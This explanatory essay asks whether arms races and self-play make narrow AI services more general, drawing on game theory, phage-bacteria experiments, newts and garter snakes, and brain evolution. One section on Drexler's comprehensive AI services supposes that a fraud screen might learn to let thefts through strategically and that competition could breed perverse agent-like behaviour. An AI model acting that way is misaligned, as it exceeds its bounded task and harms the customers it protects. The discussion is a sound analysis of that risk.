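# Adversarial co-evolution and self-play: do arms races make narrow AI systems more general?

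## Arms races, self-play and the question for narrow AI services

Adversarial co-evolution is a process in which two or more parties with opposed interests keep adapting to one another, so that each party's improvements change the problem the others face. Biologists study it in predators and prey, and in parasites and their hosts. Computer scientists use it deliberately to improve a program by matching it against opponents that also improve, often copies of the program itself. Companies face it wherever their software protects something that people want to steal.

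### A payment screen and its opponents

A bank's payment-fraud model, for example, scores each transaction in a fraction of a second, using the amount, the merchant, the device and the customer's history. If the score is above a threshold, the bank blocks the payment or asks for a further check. Suppose fraudsters are testing stolen card numbers with bursts of tiny purchases. Engineers label those cases and retrain the model, and the bursts stop getting through. The fraudsters then spread the purchases over a week. The engineers retrain again, and the fraudsters switch to taking over real customers' accounts, where the history looks legitimate. After the next retraining, they stop stealing credentials and persuade customers to send the money themselves.

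The bank's fraud screen starts as a narrow service, meaning an AI system built and deployed for one bounded task. After ten years of this contest, it might recognize many particular tricks and nothing else. It might have learned something about fraud in general and be able to block schemes nobody has tried before. Or it might have gone beyond screening and learned to model its opponents, anticipate their replies and set traps for them. The question is whether a long contest pushes such a service toward general strategy or only makes it a very good specialist.

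The deployed model usually learns nothing between retrainings. The larger system of model, data, engineers and fraud analysts adapts, and general skill could build up in that system while the model stays narrow.

### The vocabulary of contests

Strictly speaking, co-evolution requires both sides to adapt. If the fraudsters changed and the bank left its model alone, the model would go out of date. In self-play, a developer trains an agent against itself, its past versions or closely related agents. The developer controls both sides, can run millions of games, and can bring back earlier versions of the opponent. The bank, by contrast, faces only the fraudsters who target it. It can replay old transactions, but these don't show how fraudsters would react to a new defence.

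The remaining terms come from game theory. A contest is zero-sum when each participant's gain exactly balances the losses of the others. Chess and Go are zero-sum. Payment fraud is only roughly zero-sum, since blocking an honest customer costs the bank money and gives the fraudster nothing. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, retraining a fraud detector on last month's fraud produces an approximate best response to last month's fraudsters. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Exploitability is how much an opponent trained specifically against an agent can win from it. A contest is intransitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

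Rock-paper-scissors shows all of these. Suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Someone who always throws rock loses every round to a player who throws paper, so their exploitability is 1 per round, the worst possible. If they instead throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response, but it wins only half the rounds and loses a quarter, so exploitability falls to 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If they throw each a third of the time, it falls to zero, and two players who both do this are at the Nash equilibrium.

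However, a strategy can be hard to beat without being good at beating others. Against a player who always throws rock, an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every round. A bank must similarly choose between a defence tuned to its current fraudsters and one that would keep any future fraudster from taking much.

Exploitability is also hard to measure outside toy games. Researchers estimate it by training an attacker, and a weak attacker makes any agent look safe. For the bank, even the best possible defence would leave some loss, so the estimate means little unless it is compared with that minimum.

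### Four ways a race can go

A contest between adapting parties can produce four quite different histories:

- Escalation, in which each side gets better along the same line. Rough-skinned newts carry a nerve poison that some garter snakes resist, and the newts have come to make far more of it than it takes to kill any other predator.
- Broadening, in which a side becomes able to deal with more kinds of opponent or task. A screen that has met card testing and account takeover would be broadening if it then blocked a kind of fraud absent from its training data.
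- Cycling, in which strategies replace one another and return, with no lasting gain. Paper drives out rock, scissors drive out paper, and rock comes back.
- Settling, in which the parties reach strategies, or a stable mix of them, that none gains by leaving. Two competent players of noughts and crosses draw every game, and more practice changes nothing.

Real contests can mix these patterns. Tactics may cycle while both sides get steadily faster, or a race may escalate for years and then settle.

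The bank's own success rate is a poor guide to which of these is happening. If fraud takes the same share of turnover every year for a decade, the two sides may have escalated together, the fraudsters may have rotated through the same few tricks, or both sides may have stopped changing early on. Telling these apart requires testing the current model against opponents it isn't facing now. Tests on old fraud can reveal cycling, because a model in a cycle does well against last month's fraud and badly against fraud from three years ago. Testing the model on kinds of fraud it has never seen shows whether it has broadened. Arms races don't broaden either side by default, because handling more kinds of opponent usually reduces speed, growth or accuracy.

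### Three meanings of "more general"

In the most modest sense, a more general agent is one with wider range, meaning it can handle a larger share of the opponents in the same contest, including ones it has never met. A payment-fraud screen with wide range stops a new scam on its first day, but it is still only scoring payments for fraud.

In a more demanding sense, a system becomes more general if it gets better at new tasks in the same setting. For example, the fraud screen, or a lightly adapted version of it, could be tested on finding money laundering or merchants close to bankruptcy in the same stream of payments. If its years of adapting to fraudsters help with those tasks, it has learned something about payments and not only about fraudsters.

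The most demanding meaning of "more general" is transfer to other domains, where the skill applies to different inputs and goals, such as finding a flaw in software or bargaining over a contract. People who hope or fear that competition produces general intelligence usually have this meaning in mind.

Success in one of these senses is weak evidence of success in the next. For example, Google DeepMind researchers trained an agent called AdA in a simulated three-dimensional world with some 25 billion possible task variants. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how AdA gradually became able to solve an ever wider set of environments held out from its training. This is a real gain on new tasks in the same setting, but it gives no particular reason to expect AdA to do anything useful outside that simulated world.

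### When a process keeps producing something new

Escalation and broadening both raise the question of how long they can go on, and for this the word *open-ended* needs a stricter sense than "still running". Hughes and colleagues supply one, and they make it relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, game strategies or theorems. The observer fits a statistical model to everything seen up to time t and uses it to predict the artifact that will appear at some later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it meets two conditions:

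- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, some artifact further ahead will always be harder to predict.
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more of the history the observer has studied, the better the prediction of any given later artifact.

Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program trained partly by self-play, passes their test. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it reaches in training. Its moves seem improbable to expert players, but they win. Experts can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying its games, but it goes on to find strategies that beat even those who have.

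A television showing random noise is learnable but not novel. An observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and from then on no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the set to channels with arbitrary new distributions, surprise may return at every switch, but the system is no longer learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

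Taken literally, the novelty condition has to hold forever, which is impossible in a game like Go that has a finite number of strategies. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. They put AdA's at about one month of training, after which novelty starts to level off. The useful questions are therefore how long a process stays open-ended and for whom. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs that would teach an engineering student a great deal.

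The definition is fairly demanding when applied to the four outcomes. A contest that has settled produces nothing new, and one that cycles stops surprising an observer who has watched a full cycle. Even escalation can fail the definition if it is so regular that the observer can predict it by extending the trend. But the definition doesn't require generality, so a process can meet it by producing new things for a long time within one narrow domain. AlphaGo meets it, yet Hughes and colleagues still class AlphaGo as a narrow system whose kind of self-play can't by itself lead to discoveries that combine insight from distant fields.

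### Running to stay in the same place

The suspicion that all this adaptation may lead to no progress comes from the study of fossils. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that, within a given group of organisms, the probability of extinction stays roughly constant over time, so a species that has lasted ten million years is no safer than a young one. This is odd if species get steadily better adapted. Van Valen explained it by proposing that species make up much of one another's environment. When one improves, its competitors' surroundings get worse, they evolve in turn, and none gains a lasting advantage. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. In *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis*,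 a post published after Van Valen's death, the scientist who blogs as rpg (2010) wrote that biologists had largely forgotten or superseded the paper's details but kept its picture of populations evolving in constantly changing surroundings.

Van Valen had applied the idea to whole groups over geological time. Six years later, Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species* applied it to particular traits in pairs of lineages. An adaptation in a predator changes the selection pressure on its prey, the prey evolves a counter-adaptation, and if this continues in both directions, the result may be an unstable, runaway escalation. Under their life-dinner principle, the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Rabbits are under stronger selection than foxes because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs also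 classified races by whether the two sides are symmetric or asymmetric and, independently, by whether the race runs within a species or between species.

Those categories also apply fairly well to machines. Self-play in Go is close to a symmetric race within one species. The bank and the fraudsters are in an asymmetric race, and the life-dinner principle may favour the fraudsters, because they earn nothing when they fail, while the bank can write off a small loss. Van Valen's Red Queen dynamics, in which each side must keep adapting just to hold its place, are compatible with an arms race. They describe each side's standing relative to the other, while an arms race describes the traits themselves. The distinction matters when reading evidence, because the traits may keep improving while the relative standing stays flat.

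### Why it matters for services

Whether competition makes narrow AI systems more general matters for a proposal about how to get very capable AI safely. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services instead of a single general agent with its own goals. Some of these services would develop new ones, and together they would cover any task people want done. He called this comprehensive AI services. In a short entry on the Alignment Forum, Sotala (2020) defined a service as an AI system that performs some task, where the result, the resources used and the time taken are all bounded. Under this definition, even superhuman translation that draws on a detailed understanding of history and engineering is a service.

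Much of the safety in this scheme comes from the services staying bounded. Drexler expected them to stay bounded because, he argued, optimising a system for a task constrains it. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Abilities that don't serve the task use computation, so a process that penalises computation will remove them, and it will do so more thoroughly the harder it optimises. His argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalises resource use and side effects.

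Fraudsters can change what the fraud screen's task includes, whereas a translation system's task stays fairly fixed. Knowledge of how romance scams unfold was useless to the screen while fraudsters were testing card numbers, but became relevant once they began persuading customers to pay. Cost-sensitive optimisation would then keep that knowledge, and might favour anything else that helps against an opponent who thinks ahead. Some researchers go further and argue that sufficiently varied tasks favour systems that learn to search and plan internally.

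Drexler has a good answer to part of this. Broad knowledge does not imply broad aims, as the translator shows, so a screen could gain enormous range and still only score payments. He also thought competition would mostly push people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed counts. On strategy, where speed matters less and the stakes are higher, people can take a machine's advice but decide for themselves. On that view, the bank's model blocks payments in milliseconds and the fraud team decides what to do about the gang.

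The answer is weaker where the contest rewards a change of objective. A fraud screen scored on each transaction separately gains nothing by letting a small theft through to learn how a gang operates. A system scored on total losses over a year might, and a bank that is losing to patient opponents has an incentive to build one. Drexler himself noted that evolution had produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, which made the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour in AI a real concern. He wanted researchers to study, among other questions, how and under what conditions evolutionary pressure could produce perverse strategic behaviour in systems that are nominally not agents.

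## Hosts and parasites: how defences broaden and what stops them

Biologists can answer part of Drexler's question by experiment, because bacteria and the viruses that kill them evolve quickly enough to watch. The experiments measure range, the most modest of the three senses of "more general". A bacterium's range is the number of strains of the virus it can resist, and a virus's range is the number of strains of the bacterium it can infect. Whether range grows during a contest depends on how infection works and on the disadvantages of having a broad range.

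### Two models of infection

The gene-for-gene model, as Dennehy (2012) explains in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, goes back to Flor, an early student of flax and the rust fungus that attacks it. A host carries genes that each let it recognise one particular molecule in the parasite, and when it recognises one, it stops the infection. A parasite escapes by no longer making that molecule. Suppose there are two such molecules, numbered 1 and 2, and a host can have a detector for either, both or neither. Infection succeeds only when the host has no detector for anything the parasite carries:

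| | Host with no detector | Host detecting 1 | Host detecting 2 | Host detecting 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite carrying 1 and 2 | infects | fails | fails | fails |
| Parasite carrying only 2 | infects | infects | fails | fails |
| Parasite carrying only 1 | infects | fails | infects | fails |
| Parasite carrying neither | infects | infects | infects | infects |

At first, the hosts detect nothing and the parasites carry both molecules. A mutant host that detects molecule 1 resists every parasite around it and spreads. A parasite without molecule 1 can infect both the new hosts and the old ones, so it spreads in turn. The hosts then add a detector for molecule 2, and the parasites drop molecule 2. Each new type keeps its predecessor's abilities and adds to them, so selection keeps favouring broader resistance in hosts and a broader range in parasites. The parasite's range grows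 from one of the four host types to two, then to all four. Biologists call this pattern arms race dynamics. With two molecules it ends after two rounds, and it continues only as long as hosts evolve new detectors.

The matching-alleles model assumes a different kind of recognition. (An allele is a variant of a gene.) The host attacks whatever it identifies as foreign, and a parasite gets in only if it matches the host's own type. Each parasite therefore fits one host:

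| | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite a | infects | fails | fails |
| Parasite b | fails | infects | fails |
| Parasite c | fails | fails | infects |

Suppose 80% of hosts are type A and 10% each are types B and C, and parasites a, b and c each infect only the matching type. Parasite a has the most hosts, so it spreads. Type A hosts then die in large numbers, B and C become more common, and parasites b and c do better than a. If B becomes the most common host, b spreads in turn. Rare hosts are safer than common ones, so the frequencies keep shifting, but after a thousand rounds each parasite still infects only one of the three host types. Biologists call this cycle fluctuating selection, and often "Red Queen dynamics", which is a narrower use of the phrase than Van Valen's.

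Real infections probably lie somewhere between the two tables. According to Dennehy, most of the evidence from bacteria and their viruses fits the gene-for-gene model better. For example, Flores and colleagues pooled 37 experimental studies and found a nested pattern, in which the hosts of a virus that infects few hosts tend to be a subset of the hosts of a virus that infects more.

The contrast between steady growth and cycling also depends on breadth having no drawback. Usually it has one, which biologists call the cost of generalism. Suppose each detector slows the host's growth a little, and each dropped molecule slows the parasite's. Once the parasite carrying neither molecule is everywhere, detectors stop nothing but still slow growth, so hosts without them outgrow the rest. The parasite carrying both molecules multiplies fastest in those hosts, so it returns, and detecting molecule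 1 becomes worthwhile again. Range rises and falls, so the gene-for-gene model cycles too.

Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017), in *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*, modelled three kinds of infection mathematically. In the first, a stronger parasite does better against every host. In the second, parasites vary in how many kinds of host they can infect, as in the gene-for-gene table. In the third, a parasite must match its host to infect it. When greater range and strength involved no trade-offs, hosts and parasites evolved to the most extreme values the model allowed, except where infection required a match. With trade-offs, the models without a matching rule could produce regular cycles, whereas matching produced only irregular swings that depended on chance mutations. So hosts and parasites can cycle even when no parasite specialises on a particular host.

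Best and colleagues also argue that fitness costs or physiological limits eventually stop every arms race. The long-run outcome is then either an equilibrium or fluctuating selection, and in a constant environment only fluctuating selection produces indefinite change. Their model could not have produced endless growth, because its equations put fixed limits on the traits, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence that real organisms reach such limits.

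### A bacterium and its virus

The first laboratory arms races between bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, were short. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reviews early experiments, which mostly used the laboratory strain *E. coli* B. The races lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a cycle is one round of new resistance followed by one round of restored infectivity. Each race stopped when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not evolve to overcome.

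Lenski and Levin, two of the early experimenters, blamed an asymmetry in the mutations available to each side. Many mutations can make a bacterium resistant by altering or removing the surface molecule to which the virus attaches, but few give the virus the ability to bind something new. Dennehy reports their estimate that a suitable virus mutant would take more than seven years to appear in one 15-millilitre culture.

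*Pseudomonas fluorescens* SBW25, a strain from a sugar beet leaf, and its virus, Φ2, have been a much better pair for studying co-evolution than *E. coli* B and its viruses. Buckling and Rainey reported in 2002 that as SBW25 and Φ2 evolved together, the bacteria steadily came to resist a wider range of viruses, and the viruses to infect a wider range of bacteria. Researchers have since kept the two co-evolving for some 450 bacterial generations. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that *E. coli* B may have been a poor subject because it had spent a long time in laboratories, had defects in a surface molecule that many viruses use, and faced viruses that were already highly adapted to it.

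Koskella and Brockhurst think long arms races may be typical of new pairings, where neither side has a history of adapting to the other. One case that supports this is a virus called λ, which had only short contests with *E. coli* B until it evolved the ability to enter through a surface protein it had never used before. After that, the two had a long arms race.

Even the long races slow down. Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined tests of infectivity in *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 with sequences of the viral gene for the tail fibre, which probably helps the virus adapt to new hosts. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, new resistant bacteria and new infective viruses repeatedly swept through the cultures. Then the range of viruses the bacteria could resist and the range of bacteria the viruses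 could infect both stopped growing, at intermediate values, while particular types of bacteria and virus kept rising and falling in frequency.

Hall and colleagues concluded that the arms race stopped because generalism increasingly reduced fitness. Dennehy points out that viruses able to infect every bacterium, and bacteria able to resist every virus, had appeared in some of the populations. They failed to take over, so something must have been selecting against them. In the other populations, a shortage of suitable mutations could still have played a part, as in the *E. coli* experiments. This applies especially to the virus, which seems to need several mutations in sequence to become broadly infective, while a bacterium can become broadly resistant with one.

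There is also direct evidence that resistance and generalism have drawbacks. Bacteria resist Φ2 by changing molecules in their outer surface that also do other jobs, and the altered versions do those jobs worse. Generalist viruses seem to grow more slowly, although biologists don't understand exactly why. In soil, where resistance reduces the same bacterium's fitness much more than in a rich laboratory medium, the contest fluctuates from the start.

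An experiment may miss a defence's drawbacks. A related bacterium, *Pseudomonas phaseolicola*, becomes immune to a virus called Φ6 by losing the hair-like structures that the virus attaches to. The mutants grow as well as any others in a flask, but outside the laboratory the bacterium uses those hairs to hold on to leaves. A fraud team could make the same mistake if it counted the fraud that a broad new rule stopped but not the honest customers it turned away.

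### Testing each side against the other's past and future

Biologists use a time-shift test to tell whether an arms race is slowing down or cycling. They test parasites from one point in time against hosts from the parasites' past, present and future, so they need stored hosts and parasites. Bacteria and viruses survive freezing, and the digital hosts and parasites in the Avida software are even easier to store. A bank that tests its current fraud model on old fraud is doing half of a time-shift test, and would also need to run its old models on current fraud to complete it.

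The time shift is the date of the hosts minus the date of the parasites. If viruses from the fourth round of an experiment meet bacteria from the tenth, the shift is 6, and the bacteria come from the viruses' future. In an arms race, infectivity should fall steadily as the shift increases, because viruses can overcome past defences but not those that haven't evolved yet. If the viruses' host range only rises and falls, some periods will have broader viruses than others, but infectivity will show no steady trend with the shift. If the viruses specialise on whichever hosts are around, they should do best at or near a shift of zero. Researchers who sampled viruses from horse chestnut leaves every month found roughly this pattern. The viruses were best at infecting bacteria from their own time or the recent past.

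Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, used the test to find out whether the food supply determines if coevolution takes the form of an arms race or fluctuation. They grew twelve communities of *P. fluorescens* and Φ2, six in a rich medium and six in a medium with a tenth of the nutrients. Every 48 hours they moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, twelve times, and froze a sample after every second transfer. If the bacteria grew back to their old density each time, the experiment lasted about 80 generations, well short of the 200 to 250 after which the arms race had slowed in earlier experiments.

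The researchers isolated 20 bacteria and 20 viruses from each of a community's six frozen samples, which made 120 of each. They tested every virus on every bacterium from the same community, for a total of 14,400 pairings per community and 172,800 in the whole experiment. In each test, they put a tiny drop of virus on a lawn of bacteria and looked a day later for the clear patches that mark an infection.

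Viruses did significantly better against past bacteria than against future ones, a signature of an arms race, in five of the six high-nutrient communities but only two of the six low-nutrient ones. With only twelve communities, this difference could be due to chance. If the seven communities with the signature were spread at random between the two groups, at least five would be high-nutrient about one time in eight.

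Ranges in the low-nutrient communities varied over time about as much as those in the rich medium, but in three of the six communities both infectivity and resistance changed significantly without any overall direction. Generalists evolved readily, but types with narrower ranges frequently replaced them, so here too mutations for breadth were available but didn't last. Specialisation of the matching kind contributed very little in either medium.

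An earlier study of the same communities tested whole populations instead of single clones, and it detected only that the rich medium made the arms race faster. A population can look broad because a few of its members are generalists, or because it contains many specialists with different narrow ranges. Similarly, a bank that runs forty narrow fraud detectors side by side can cover a wide range of fraud even though no single detector does.

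Lopez Pascua and colleagues also built a model in which a host pays for wide resistance with a lower birth rate and a parasite pays for a wide infection range by spreading less easily to each host it can infect. As they lowered the cost of resistance, the outcome changed in this order:

1. At high cost, both sides keep the narrowest possible range.
2. At a somewhat lower cost, they settle on an intermediate range, or split into types with different ranges that live side by side.
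3. At a lower cost still, range rises and falls in cycles.
4. When resistance is cheap, both sides go to the widest range available.

Larger populations have the same effect as a smaller fitness penalty for resistance. Hosts in larger populations meet parasites more often, so resistance helps them more often and is worth a larger penalty. Both explanations apply to the experiment, since richer medium reduces the penalty and also supports more bacteria.

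Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) found that rapid switching between rich and poor media also held back the arms race between the same bacterium and virus (*Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*). Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) found that starting with two types of the virus instead of one had the same effect (*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*).

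Where a virus attaches to a bacterium also affects how the two coevolve, because it determines what the bacterium must give up to resist. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes an experiment with six viruses of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The viruses that attached to its pili, hair-like structures that it needs for movement, produced fluctuating selection, because bacteria with fewer pili moved poorly. The viruses that attached to other surface molecules produced arms races.

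Sometimes the arms race ends because the parasite dies out. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, found that the virus Φ2 was more likely to die out when nutrients were scarce and when the cultures were kept well mixed. In the nutrient-poor medium, high bacterial resistance made the virus's extinction more likely.

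### An alga that ended the race

More recent work has followed what happens after one side becomes fully general. In *High parasite diversity maintained after an alga-virus coevolutionary arms race*, Lievens, Kühn and colleagues (2024) studied the single-celled alga *Chlorella variabilis* and a virus that bursts its cells. Their samples came from an experiment in which the two lived together for 90 days in four constantly shaken vessels, with a tenth of the liquid replaced daily. An arms race occurred in three of the vessels, and the researchers analysed two of those.

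In both vessels, the alga evolved new resistance three times and the virus widened its host range twice. Time-shift tests on individual viruses confirmed that their host ranges had grown before the third algal defence appeared, after about two months. That defence resisted viruses from every stage of the experiment, and the virus never overcame it.

This didn't kill off the virus. Resistant algae grow more slowly, so a minority of faster-growing algae that the virus could still infect persisted. The viruses living on them remained varied, some with wide host ranges and others with narrower ones. When Lievens and colleagues tracked the viruses with wide and intermediate host ranges in one vessel, the numbers of each swung sharply, and the two types mostly multiplied at different times. So the alga had evolved as broad a defence as it needed against the virus, while the virus population kept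 fluctuating.

Lievens and colleagues expected viruses with a wide host range to survive or reproduce less well than the others, but they found no clear sign of this after the race had ended. The test was weak, partly because they measured growth in the original alga and not in the algae that the viruses were then infecting. Chance may also explain some of the swings in how common each type of virus was. At one low point, only about ten infectious wide-range viruses would have met an algal cell in a day, and a single successful infection releases about 1,500 new viruses, so a few lucky encounters could make one type common whether or not it was fitter. The disadvantage of generalism is therefore well supported for the alga but uncertain for its virus.

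### Newts and garter snakes

Some arms races end because one side escapes. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared toxic newts with the garter snakes that eat them at 28 places along 2,000 kilometres of western North America. The newts' poison, tetrodotoxin, blocks the sodium channels that nerves and muscles need to fire. A single newt can carry enough to kill 10 to 20 people.

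To measure a snake's resistance, biologists time it crawling, inject it with a known dose of the poison and time it again. Hanifin and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how much poison a typical local snake would have to swallow to lose half its speed, and compared this with the amount in the skin of local newts. They called a place matched if eating a local newt could leave the average snake with between 15% and 85% of its normal speed. Within that range, more resistance still helps a snake and more poison still protects a newt. Above 85%, every snake can eat every newt it catches, so small improvements make no difference to either animal.

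Ten of the 28 places fell outside the band, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. At six of these, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only their ancestors' slight resistance, so the race had probably never started. At the other four, quite toxic newts lived alongside the most resistant snakes known. Hanifin and colleagues concluded that both sides had escalated there until the snakes escaped. At one of these four, Willow Creek in California, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in the sodium channel of their muscles.

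The snakes altered one protein that the poison attacks, which didn't make them better hunters in general, and resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly. Their success also removed the pressure to improve further, because once every snake can eat every newt, selection on both species stops until mutation or migration brings in something new. A fraud team that found a complete defence against one kind of theft would likewise face little pressure to improve that defence.

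The result goes against the life-dinner principle, which would favour the newts. Hanifin and colleagues suggest that dangerous prey may reverse this advantage, since a snake that misjudges a newt can die too. They also mention that one or a few genes may control resistance, so a snake population could move far ahead in a single step.

However, the evidence comes from comparing places, not from following one population over time, and nobody can run a time-shift test with newts from the distant past. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, tested how much of the pattern the race itself explains. At nine places in Washington and Oregon, they compared resistance and toxicity with the animals' wider genetic differences and the local environment. The snakes' resistance varied from place to place in a way that relatedness alone couldn't explain,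 which suggests that they had adapted to their local newts. But relatedness between newt populations predicted newt toxicity better than the environment or the snakes' resistance did. So the snakes have fairly clearly responded to the newts, though the evidence that the newts responded to the snakes is weaker.

### Did a social arms race build the human brain?

These contests produced wider ranges at best. A more ambitious claim is that competition between people enlarged the human brain, which has tripled in size since the australopithecines and uses a lot of energy. According to one family of theories, those who could outwit rivals, spot deception and hold alliances together left more descendants, so everyone else needed to be cleverer too. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006) cites papers on the social function of intellect, on the link between neocortex size and deception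 in primates, and on "coalitionary arms races" as an explanation for extraordinary human intelligence. If these theories are right, a race among members of one species produced abilities that turned out to be useful for almost everything.

Most of the evidence has been correlational. If species with more complicated social lives have bigger brains, social life may have driven brain growth, bigger brains may have made the social life possible, or something else may have caused both. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to identify causes with a model. They started from measurements of how much energy brain tissue uses, expressed the social hypotheses mathematically, and calculated what brain and body sizes would evolve under each.

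According to ZME Science (2018), the researchers arrived at a mix of 60% ecological challenges, such as finding food, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups. That leaves nothing for rivalry between individuals, the core of the Machiavellian story. The percentages also don't show how much each factor enlarged the brain. In the same model, according to the AFP report *How human brains became so big* (2018), cooperation went with smaller brains, probably because individuals who can rely on one another's resources can save energy. Social demands did not produce brains of human size. Harder ecological problems did enlarge brains, and González-Forero told AFP that the combination of a hard environment and culture, meaning the ability to learn skills from others, probably set humans apart.

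This is a serious challenge to the social arms race, but it comes from a model whose answers depend on how each hypothesis is translated into equations. The account has also changed since. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) found, in a later model, that brain size grew because it was genetically correlated with the development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries, not because of direct selection for bigger brains. This correlation arose only under certain conditions, which again included a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. On this account, an ability's usefulness is little evidence of whether selection for that ability produced it.

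González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that human brain expansion happened only once and can't be studied by experiment. They propose choosing among models by how well each reproduces the fossil record and human development. Nobody has tested the social arms race explanation with anything like the tests done on bacteria and their viruses. Other people still matter in González-Forero's explanation, but mainly as a source of skills to copy.

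## Why competing learners circle, forget or stall

In the laboratory races between bacteria and viruses, range usually stopped growing because a broader range had drawbacks. Competing programs can fail to improve even without such drawbacks. In a small enough game, anyone can work through the failure by hand.

### Answering the latest opponent

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing against itself. It starts by always throwing rock, and at each step it replaces its latest version with the best response to that version. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so after three steps the program is back to always throwing rock, as it will be after 3,000. Each version beats the one before it in every round, but exploitability stays at 1 per round. A time-shift test would reveal the cycle, since the third version loses to the first and the fourth draws with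 it.

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown published a method called fictitious play, in which a player answers the average of everything its opponents have done so far. Suppose the same program uses this rule on its own record. When two throws are equally good, it picks the one it hasn't just used:

| Round | Throw | Rocks, papers, scissors so far | Exploitability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
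| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |

In round 3 the program repeats paper because, against a record of one rock and one paper, paper wins once and draws once, while scissors win once and lose once. By round 300 it has thrown 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors, and the best opponent could gain an average of only 1/300 per round against that mixture. If the program repeated its last throw whenever that throw tied for best, its runs of the same throw would get longer. Exploitability would then shrink more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, but it would still approach zero.

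The program still plays one move at a time, so an opponent who knows it will play rock will win. But the mixture of all its past versions becomes hard to beat, which is one reason developers keep old opponents.

### Winning every round and getting worse

No throw in rock-paper-scissors is better than another, so cycling through them does no harm. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduced number games to study cases where players can be better or worse. In one of these games, each player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better on both. A match compares only the number on which the two players differ least, and the player with the higher value wins.

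In a game where each player is a pair of numbers, and the higher value wins on whichever number the two players are closest, the players (1,6), (4,5) and (2,4) beat each other in a cycle. (1,6) beats (4,5) by 6 to 5 on the second number, (4,5) beats (2,4) by 5 to 4 on the second number, and (2,4) beats (1,6) by 2 to 1 on the first.

Suppose a population is made up entirely of (4,5) players. A (1,6) mutant appears, wins all its games and takes over. Then a (2,4) mutant appears, beats every (1,6) and takes over in turn. Each new type beat the one it replaced, but the population is now lower on both numbers than when it started. In the lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*, which describes Watson and Pollack's simulations, Noble says that competition in this kind of game could push the players' true quality down, and that random drift wasn't the cause.

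But learners don't necessarily circle in a game that contains such loops. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analysed a very simple learner that makes a small random change to itself and keeps the change if the new version beats the old one. They proved that in Watson and Pollack's game this learner improves at a constant average speed, and that its chance of losing to an early ancestor falls towards zero.

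Half of all small changes produce a winner. Half of those winners are higher on both numbers, and the other half gain a little on one number and lose more on the other. Averaged over all winners, each number still rises by about 0.12 times the largest change allowed.

Funes and Pujals found that the learner wanders aimlessly only when the winning changes in different directions cancel out exactly, which almost no game satisfies. In some other games, the winning changes add up to movement in a losing direction, so later versions almost always lose to early ones. Holding a tournament among many mutants at each step fixes this problem, but it doesn't help when the changes cancel out exactly. Their main result assumes that the numbers describing a strategy can grow without limit. When those numbers have a ceiling, the learner may approach an unbeatable corner of the space without ever settling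 there. Three strategies that beat one another in a loop are therefore weak evidence that a real contest is cycling, because the average direction of all the winning changes matters more.

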